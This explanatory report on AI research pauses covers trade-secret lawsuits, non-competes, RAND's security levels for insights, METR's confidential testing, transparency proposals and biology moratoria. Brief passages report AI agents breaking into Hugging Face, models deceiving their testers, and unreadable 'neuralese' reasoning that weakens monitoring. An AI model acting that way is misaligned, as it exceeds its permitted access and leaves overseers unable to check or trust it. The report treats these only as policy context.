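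The act also protects departing employees by barring judges from using it to stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions a judge places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. Courts in some states have gone further under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which assumes that a person in a similar job cannot help using the old employer's secrets. In 1994 a federal judge in Illinois relied on it to keep a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months. California, home to most of the leading American labs, rejects the doctrine. California courts think the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete clause, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains.

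### Eight people leave xAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI sued one of them, Xuechen Li, in August and OpenAI in September. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), xAI alleged that one engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. It alleged that another had copied files to his own device, including a recording of a meeting in which Elon Musk discussed the company's plans. It also alleged that two people had kept work chats and that one had tried and failed to open an internal document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. It did not accuse two others of taking anything. Li denies wrongdoing.

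Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. Two of the departing employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took files. Lin found this was not enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them, and xAI had not alleged that anyone used the files at OpenAI. Possessing a secret is not by itself misappropriation. She thought xAI might have a case against a couple of the employees, but a company that was liable for whatever its recruits took beforehand would run a risk every time it hired.

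xAI's second attempt concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood, and wanted secrets about the Grok 4 model. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin ruled in June that asking candidates about their earlier work is routine, and that one could not infer from it that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. This time she did not let xAI try again.

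The June ruling does not make it lawful to reveal secrets in an interview. But a candidate can convey an idea and part of a recipe in an hour of talking about past work, and the former employer has to show that the interviewer was seeking confidential information. The employer will rarely have a record of the conversation.

xAI's quick success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. In September 2025 it won a temporary order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information. OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li therefore never worked there, and xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything Li allegedly took.

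Even if a recruit starts work, it is hard to prove that a secret went into an AI model, because nobody outside the company can see how it trained the model. Beck Reed Riden suggests that speed can be evidence. In 2019 the self-driving company WeRide persuaded a court that a rival could not have developed its driving abilities independently in the ten weeks after a senior WeRide employee left. The same inference would often be wrong in AI. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released its first one, but DeepSeek had been working on a similar method for months.

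### Files, parts and prototypes

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer hardware, but it shows what a stronger case looks like. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* reports Apple's claim that a former engineer kept a company laptop, found a flaw that still let him into Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of files after joining OpenAI, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages. Apple also alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief, a 24-year Apple veteran, asked candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to interviews.

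Unlike xAI, Apple accuses people who were already working for OpenAI, including a senior executive, and it has messages from its own devices to support the claims. Apple says OpenAI has hired about 400 of its former employees. In the Reuters article *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School says that hiring hundreds of people is not illegal in California, but that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem.

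In October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees now at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to order an inspection of every device that might hold Apple's secrets. Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed information and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination.

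OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. It also says that someone who left Apple for OpenAI and later returned had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts, though Apple says it found no evidence of this. According to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026), the trial will not start until July 2027, a year after Apple sued.

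### The engineer who copied Google's files

Criminal cases can lead to prison, but they take even longer. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google employee, began stealing files in 2022, when an early-stage Chinese company was courting him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

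In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as those charges required (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

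More than four years passed between Ding's first thefts and his sentence, far longer than any lab has proposed to pause. The threat of prison may still deter people from copying files. It is unlikely to deter them from using what they remember, because that doesn't leave copied documents like the thousands of pages Ding's prosecutors had to show the jury.

### Where a lab can make people wait

Misuse of know-how is hard to prove, so many employers prefer a non-compete clause, which requires no proof that anyone used a secret. California has refused to enforce such clauses for over a century. According to Mondaq's *The Non-Compete Competition*, in 2024 the state added notice requirements for employers and statutory damages, and declared the clauses void regardless of where the employee had signed them.

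The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to extend the ban to nearly the whole country. Its *Non-Compete Clause Rule* (2024) would have stopped employers from imposing new non-competes on any worker, while leaving existing ones for senior executives in force. A Texas tax firm sued, and a federal judge found that the agency had probably exceeded its authority and blocked the rule before it took effect. The FTC stopped defending the rule in September 2025 and withdrew it in February 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026). The agency now acts against individual employers whose clauses are too broad.

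The rules therefore depend on the state. Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, will void all non-competes from 30 June 2027. According to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026), the ban includes terms that make people forfeit money for joining a competitor, so a lab there could not make departing staff forfeit shares for joining a rival. Florida, by contrast, has allowed non-competes of up to four years for well-paid employees since July 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026*.

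British employers can make departing staff wait before starting a rival job in two ways. An employee on garden leave serves out their notice period at home on full pay. They are still under contract, so they owe the company loyalty and cannot work for anyone else. A non-compete clause restricts work for competitors after the contract ends. English courts enforce one only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and they will not shorten an excessive clause to make it enforceable. In November 2025 the government began consulting on whether to limit or ban non-competes.

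Some accounts call the paid wait of six to twelve months at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, garden leave and others call it a non-compete, but the delay for the rival is the same. DeepMind still lost ground in Zeki's figures on hiring and departures, perhaps partly because many of its researchers work in California.

### What happened in Michigan

Michigan banned non-competes from 1905 until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting the state's antitrust law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors' moves between employers. After the repeal, Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that had continued not to enforce non-competes. The drop was about twice as large for inventors whose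 skills were specific to their company and for those in narrow technical fields. The people who run an AI lab's largest training jobs would fit both descriptions.

The study left out moves by people who did not patent. Its data also did not show which inventors had signed a clause, so the effect on those who had may have been larger than the estimate. The study controlled for changes in the car industry, but competition for workers in 1980s Michigan was nothing like the competition for AI researchers.

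*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that enforcement after the repeal also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest among those whose work was most influential and who collaborated most. If one state or country imposed such restraints during a pause, it might lose some of the people it most wanted to keep.

These studies measured staff movement, and knowledge can spread without it. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) come closer to measuring the effect on knowledge. They found that patenting, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 16 to 19 per cent over the ten years after states made non-competes easier to enforce. This is consistent with less knowledge passing between companies. But the fall took years, and it includes any loss of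 good ideas at the companies the clauses were meant to protect.

### Is twelve months long enough?

In ordinary competition, a year of garden leave is long enough for most of a departing researcher's secrets to lose their value. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly three to ten months, so a follower will have matched much of what the researcher knew by the time the leave ends.

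A pause keeps the leader's know-how valuable for longer. Suppose a group of researchers resigns on the first day, serves its garden leave, joins the follower and brings half of the knowledge that still separates the two labs. With a six-month raw lead and a catch-up time of twelve months, the constant-speed version of Gan's model gives these results:

| Garden leave | Months of lead lost to the departures |
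|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| 3 months | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 2.4 |
| 9 months | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 0 |

Three months of leave hardly helps, because the gap is still large when the researchers join the follower. Twelve months removes the loss, but only because the follower has caught up without them by then. If catching up really takes seven to nine months, nine months of leave would be enough.

The table leaves out the researchers' general skill, such as knowing how to rescue a failing training run. That skill loses less of its value over a year than the secrets do, and the follower will benefit from it long after the secrets are out of date.

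A year's full salary also covers only part of what a departing researcher would have earned, since AI researchers earn much of their pay in shares. A rival that wants someone badly enough can make up the difference and wait for the year to end.

### The case for letting people go

Restraints on changing jobs bind researchers whether or not their employer is slowing down. If a lab that refuses to slow down can enforce a twelve-month wait before joining a competitor, a researcher who objects must either stay or spend a year out of a fast-moving field. If OpenAI could have enforced such a wait, Jan Leike could not have gone straight to Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders could not have started a competitor so soon after leaving. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director then at Microsoft, publicly urged DeepMind staff in 2025 not to sign contracts with these restraints, and said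 that people regularly asked him how to get out of theirs.

Researchers who change labs also spread knowledge that everyone needs. Someone who has seen a model deceive its testers will recognise the problem at the next lab, and a paused lab should want rivals to know about it. But the same person probably also knows how to make the model more capable.

A cap on the length, full compensation for lost shares, and an exception for people who move to a regulator, university or safety organisation would answer some of these objections. An exception for people who join a safer competitor would be much harder to write, because every lab would claim to be safer.

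### What a pause could use now

A lab that paused tomorrow could enforce the confidentiality agreements its staff have already signed, collect their devices, hold exit interviews and monitor unusual downloads. If it caught someone with its files, it could get a court order against them within days, as xAI did. These measures all deal with copied material. In Britain, the lab could also use any garden leave and non-compete terms already in its contracts, but staff would have to agree to new ones, and a pause would be a bad time to ask them. A California lab could pay departing staff to stay at home for a few months, but it probably could not enforce the agreement if a rival offered them more.

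Without new legislation, labs that paused together would risk breaking antitrust law if they promised not to hire each other's researchers. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies abandon such promises, and in 2015 four of them paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees. An agreement to impose the same garden leave at every lab could raise similar problems. Congress could write an exemption for a pause, or let a government agency set the terms.

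Holding California researchers to a paid wait before they join a competitor would require a change in state law or a federal statute that overrode it. A federal agency acting alone would risk being blocked by the courts, as the FTC was when it tried to make a national rule on noncompete contracts. Congress could limit the statute to the few hundred people who know most about training frontier models and have it expire when the pause ends. Even then, a researcher could resign, move abroad and start work there unless export controls on know-how or the new country's courts prevented it.

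## What would it take to keep insights secret during a slowdown?

Pay and lawsuits cannot erase what a departing researcher remembers, but a lab can limit how much each person learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built much of their RAND study around that idea. They describe five levels of security for insights, one for each of five classes of attacker.

### Five levels of security

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

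| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second check besides the password, encrypted disks, software that detects intruders | Almost none |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A habit of sharing research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Low |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, a ban on personal devices and USB sticks, software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff | Noticeable |
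| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Networks with no outside connection, separate encryption keys for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work | Heavy |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Security clearances, one compartment per person, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Security comes first, even when systems are down |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs probably meet the first two levels already, and they compare level 3 to normal practice at defence contractors. Level 4 would extend into private life, requiring staff to report relationships, follow social media rules and take compulsory holidays, so that anything odd could come to light while they were away. Even for level 5, they say only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is meant for.

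A lab can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. In the study's example, a lab with level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights would keep its weights safe from most state hackers but leave its methods exposed to a criminal gang.

### Dr Chen's question

From level 2 upwards, the main tool is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information their work requires. The study illustrates this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data at an AI company. Another team has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power, and she wants to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

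- No security: A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. A hacker needs only one of those accounts.
- Level 1: The company encrypts and logs the messages, but Dr Chen can open the other team's files herself, and so can anyone else with a staff login.
- Level 2: Her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of how the data affect the results.
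- Level 3: Someone on the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. It goes through a channel that logs every transfer and raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged anything before.
- Level 4: Two people have to approve the summary, and Dr Chen's copy carries a marker that would identify her if it leaked. A hacker who controlled every server her team uses could not read the other team's files.
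- Level 5: The teams work in separate sealed buildings, and Dr Chen does not know who is on the other one. Administrators pass on her request, and the answer comes back on a storage device under the eyes of two people.

From level 2 on, Dr Chen gets much the same summary, but asking follow-up questions gets harder at each level. The laser builders Collins studied often needed a second visit or a telephone call before their lasers worked. Compartments protect tacit know-how from spies partly by keeping it from colleagues as well.

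Compartments also limit what a rival gains by hiring. A recruit from the data team brings that team's knowledge, and the rival has to hire from other compartments to get the rest. But a lab that introduces compartments on the first day of a pause protects only what it discovers afterwards, which may not be much if research has really stopped.

### Why the top levels take years

Weights are files in known places, so RAND's earlier study of them could require labs, from level 2, to keep them on servers and off laptops, which rules out a whole group of attacks. Researchers need insights at their desks, in meetings and in conversation, so protecting them interferes much more with work. Level 4 requires soundproof rooms, filters that hide screens from passers-by, and shielding against radio signals.

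The experts RAND consulted agreed about compartments and the lowest security levels, but disagreed about shielded rooms. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered the rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought they were not worth the money. On the measures that slow research most, the two sides did not dispute each other's facts but differed over whether the insights were worth the disruption. Only one of the twenty experts specialised in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the study is a better guide to what would stop a spy than to how much research would suffer.

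A lab probably could not reach level 4 or 5 by itself. Both involve background checks to government standards, and level 5 also involves security clearances and buildings that meet the American standard for storing highly classified intelligence. Such buildings can take years to construct and approve. OpenAI's halts lasted weeks, and China might need only seven to twelve months to catch up with a halted United States, so a lab would have to build this protection before it paused. A lab that paused unprepared could probably do little more within weeks than restrict access to files and set up simple compartments.

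Government help would also restrict whom the lab could talk to. At level 5, only people cleared by one country would see the most sensitive insights, and the lab would not routinely share them with foreign staff or governments, so it could show a Chinese inspector little.

### Safety methods that make better products

Secrecy also conflicts with the purpose of a slowdown, because safety research, outside testing and proof that the pause is real all require a lab to disclose something.

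Safety research is hard to separate from the know-how a lab wants to keep secret. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The same procedure can teach it to refuse a request for a poison recipe or to answer more clearly.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are particularly worried about methods applied after pretraining, because small teams or even individuals can afford to use them on models that anyone can download. That is an argument for secrecy, but if the inventors had kept this method to themselves, other labs would have lacked what became a standard way of teaching a model to refuse.

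A paused lab could sort its findings by how much they would help a rival. A warning that a certain kind of training makes models deceive their testers gives away little, a test for such deception gives away somewhat more, and a method for fixing it gives away the most. The lab might share the fix in confidence with other paused labs or publish it after a delay, but a delay would leave models elsewhere without it for longer.

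### What outside testers may see

Confidential testing works to some extent. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains how METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, handles unreleased models. METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the people working on an evaluation can see the model's output, and they use a private copy of METR's software. METR (2026) also considers it very reasonable for developers to check its reports for trade secrets.

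In February 2026 METR began a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this because they cannot see the redacted material.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by the METR evaluator who ran the exercise, describes the exercise's limits. METR had to justify in advance how each thing it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk, so it could ask only about dangers it had already thought of. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss the answers. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security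 without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

METR asked all four companies whether their models reasoned in "neuralese", a form that people cannot read, instead of in English. All four said no. Safety researchers dislike neuralese because reading a model's reasoning is one of their main ways of checking on it. A yes would have been a useful warning, but rivals would also have learned that such a design could produce a leading model.

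OpenAI allowed a closer look after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three investigators found in six days on the company's premises and includes a similar statement about redactions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. About a month after the report appeared, the company dismissed him and two other safety staff. They were Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

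NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three fired employees broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and in ways that went beyond their work with METR. OpenAI denies firing them for raising concerns but has not published details.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, gave a different account:

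- Korbak's work with METR had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing the rules as it went along. He says he tried to follow them as they then stood. On X he wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that board members and executives knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
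- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. Forlini reports that the article raised concerns about whether people could still monitor the model. If Astra's design does make its reasoning harder to read, that fact is both a trade secret and something safety researchers at other labs would want to know.

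Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has withheld its evidence and the three have an obvious interest in being believed. Wang's case is about access to an inbox and has little to do with safety research. The other two cases matter more for a pause, because the men's jobs included telling outsiders about work that OpenAI also wanted to protect. Both say the rules on what they could share were unclear.

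RAND's third level suggests a partial remedy, in which a named person approves each transfer between compartments and the channel keeps a record. A lab could handle its contacts with outside testers the same way, which would protect both the company and the employee who shares something. This would be slower than the close contact the three want to preserve, and a tester waiting for approval of every answer would learn less in six days. The letter recommends that OpenAI set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the company says it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

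### Closed or open?

The more completely a lab or country stops AI research, the less it has to reveal to prove that it has slowed down. The AI Futures Project makes this point in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario it published in July 2026. Inspectors could enforce a ban on all large-scale AI research by checking declarations of chips and visiting data centres, without seeing any code. If some research is allowed to continue, as it was in the slowdowns of 2026, inspectors need to see the experiments to tell permitted ones from forbidden ones.

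The supplement compares four arrangements for a deal between the United States and China:

| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centres | Can outsiders judge safety? | Guess at the share of methods that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and experiments | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports by auditors, and the researchers themselves | Partly | 47% |
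| Algorithmic security | Finished models, but no people or messages | No | 14% |
| Complete halt | No new methods to leak | No new models to judge | None given |

The percentages are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Total transparency does not reach 100 per cent because some progress comes from large datasets, which would stay inside.

Algorithmic security, which resembles RAND's level 5, comes closest to a closed pause that protects the leader's advantage. Researchers and auditors would stay on site and could not send anything out. The leader would keep most of its methods, but everyone else would have to trust a few auditors to judge whether the research was safe. The extra time might be modest. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which know-how spreads adds only three or four months to a twelve-month lead.

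The scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" calls for total transparency. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Companies would train their models in data centres that both governments monitor. Weights and some of the data would go into a database that no human could view directly. Everything else would go into a second database, from which anyone could request material.

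Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would help prevent theft of the weights. At that speed, a three-terabyte file would take about five weeks to send, even if nothing else used the connection, and a public copy of all outgoing data would make the theft easier to notice. A method that can be described in a few sentences would still get out immediately, as the plan intends.

The project favors openness mainly because it would improve decisions. The experts who know the latest research mostly work for the companies that governments would be regulating, so their advice is not impartial. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could find mistakes in a lab's safety arguments. The second reason is that a company or a government would find it harder to gain power by training hidden loyalties into a model if anyone could inspect the training.

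The project also expects labs to race less if rivals can see every new method immediately, because none would gain a lasting advantage from a dangerous technique such as neuralese. This assumes methods are a lab's main advantage. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explains most of the performance of the best models, so labs would still compete for chips unless the agreement limited those too, as Plan A tries to do.

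According to the supplement, methods would leak to secret projects, so it proposes steering progress towards larger training runs to leave fewer new methods to leak. It also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could produce embarrassing results, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably object. The METR evaluator who likes the idea expects a more limited system based on outside audits, because full openness would destroy extremely valuable property and give up much of America's lead over China.

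Plan A also only works if rivals have accepted the same limits. A lab that paused alone and published its methods would be giving them to competitors that had not agreed to any limits.

### The dispute over sharing

RAND takes no position on which insights labs should share. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a technique that improves medical reasoning is very different from one that makes weapons easier to build, and they call the question of general improvements "highly contested". Companies have become even more secretive, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

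Sharing research has a strong record, from Google's transformer paper to DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model. Open methods also let people outside a few rich companies study the systems they depend on. Under Plan A, any safety researcher could buy computing time and run experiments on the newest models, which few people outside the leading labs can do now. A company's lead may be worth much less to everyone else than to the company, and some people would be glad to see it shrink.

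A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario used the same record to argue for secrecy. If progress comes mostly from researchers giving their ideas away, the commenter reasoned, then the best way to slow it is to stop them from sharing. The commenter wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, with Chinese officials stationed in American labs and vice versa. Otherwise, the commenter argued, someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce a dangerous AI on modest hardware, which no rule about data centres would cover.

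Another commenter doubted this was likely, arguing that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share, 88 per cent, though their figure comes from extrapolation and describes the past. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to such limits if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

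Another objection was that if only Washington and Beijing had such a method, each could use it without the other knowing. The first commenter accepted that this would still be very bad news and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

If new methods continue to need many chips, publishing them does little to help a secret project that has few. But if one turns out to need only a few, nobody can take it back once it is public. An unsure government could restrict access at first and publish later, but fewer outsiders could then check its first decisions than its later ones.

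## Did paused research in biology move elsewhere?

No AI halt has lasted long enough to show where the stopped work would go. Biology has a longer record, because biologists have halted or restricted risky experiments several times since 1974. Researchers can get around a halt by moving the work to another country, finding a funder the halt does not bind, or switching to a technique it does not cover. The route matters to a paused AI leader because a move abroad can give know-how to a rival country, while a change of funder may only move the work within the same city.

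### Recombinant DNA and the insulin race

In November 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and two colleagues reported a way to clone genes. They used enzymes to cut DNA into fragments, joined the fragments to a small piece of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the result into bacteria. Cohen (2013) recalls in *DNA cloning* that a few months later he and a colleague combined genes from unrelated species of bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so some biologists worried about what might happen if it escaped from a laboratory carrying a dangerous gene.

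In July 1974, eleven biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. The signatories could not enforce this, but Berg later wrote that everyone had complied. Cohen and Boyer both signed, so those asking for the halt included the people best able to do the work. Few other laboratories could yet have done it without their help.

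The full halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists and many from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the halt with graded precautions, so that riskier experiments needed a more secure laboratory and a weaker strain of bacteria. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach, which set four levels of laboratory security, from P-1 to P-4, and still banned a few experiments. The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they did not bind private companies, although many later followed them voluntarily.

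Some European scientists thought the American precautions were excessive. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) set up its own committee, which in one experiment put a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the mice fell ill. A participant told EMBO that the group came to regard the NIH approach as "just madness".

The guidelines mattered most in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Diabetics then injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and there were rumours of a shortage. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard worked for a year in a borrowed P-3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because Harvard had not finished its own. By July 1978 the group had a bacterial strain that made rat proinsulin, a modified form of insulin, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978).

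The human gene required stricter containment. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert describes taking the work to a P-4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. The scientists changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready for an alarm. After a month they had failed, and Chira (1978) reported in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* that a contaminated tube had ruined the results.

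That same August, Genentech, a young company in San Francisco, got bacteria to produce human insulin (Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*). Its chemists had built the genes from scratch instead of copying them from human cells. The strict rules covered only genes taken from living things, and they did not bind private companies like Genentech anyway. Building the genes was possible partly by luck. Insulin has only 51 amino acids, in two chains, so its genes were short enough to make with the chemistry of 1978, while the genes for most proteins were too long.

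Harvard therefore lost time and gained nothing by moving the work abroad, while a rival group won the race by using a different technique and funder. Britain gained little from Gilbert's visit, because his team took its know-how home. NIH loosened the guidelines that December, which removed most of the reason to travel.

NIH's control of funding also made researchers in the United States comply with its guidelines. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Commercial rivalry had tempted the laboratory to break the rules, but it needed NIH's funding. The guidelines have lasted for decades since, and NIH did not propose replacing them with broader rules until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

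### The bird flu pause

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

A US biosecurity advisory board caused an outcry by recommending that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without the details that someone could misuse. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They came from eight countries, including China, according to MDedge's *H5N1 Flu Moratorium*. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* cites a report that they modelled the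 pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier admitted they were worried about a government move to stop the research.

The pause stopped the experiments but not the spread of know-how. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. In March 2012 the advisory board reversed itself, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both appeared within a few months, during the pause, so any competent virologist could read how to do the work the leaders had agreed to pause.

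The 60-day pause lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka noted in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that regulators had begun to settle on different rules. Dutch advisers considered the enhanced level 3 laboratory in Rotterdam adequate, while Canada's public health agency wanted level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over in a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues), saying that its aims had been met "in some countries" and were close to being met in others.

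The signatories asked laboratories in the United States, and those elsewhere that used American money, to wait for the American rules. Fouchier had his Dutch approval and other sources of funding, and said he would start again within weeks. NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued its framework on 21 February, so the laboratories that waited were at a disadvantage for about a month. The framework set seven conditions for funding. The most important, in Epstein's view, was that the virus could plausibly evolve naturally. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle, because a virus that would never evolve naturally could threaten people only by escaping from a laboratory.

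Nobody seems to have used that year to overtake the researchers who had stopped, because only a handful of laboratories had the skill and secure rooms for the work, and their leaders had signed on to the pause. One American institute had also funded both of the disputed studies, and there was no product to sell.

### Twenty-one projects

American officials ordered the next halt in 2014, after government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, but the term can also mean any change that gives an organism a new property. Epstein thinks this ambiguity confused the debate for a decade.

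The halt was less strict than its reputation suggests. According to HHS, contract-funded work had to stop, but scientists with grants were asked to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could also exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Researchers objected that the orders were too broad. MERS was still infecting people, and the scientists studying it needed a small animal that could catch it. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital received an order that also stopped her surveillance of ordinary circulating flu.

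When NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, its director, Francis Collins, said that it had affected 21 projects and that officials had exempted 10 of them case by case (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). The other 11 waited more than three years, and a halt that long can end a project even when the rules allow it to restart. Collins called these 11 studies "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, and expected anyone who wanted to continue to apply again.

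The pause also applied to American-funded work abroad. Fouchier's work in Rotterdam on the H5 and H7 strains of bird flu had been approved for American funding, but it stayed on hold until the pause ended. Moving abroad would not have exempted researchers who kept their American funding. The pause did not cover work paid for by other governments or private donors. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long warned about these experiments, wanted the restrictions extended to privately funded work.

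### Did the work go to Wuhan?

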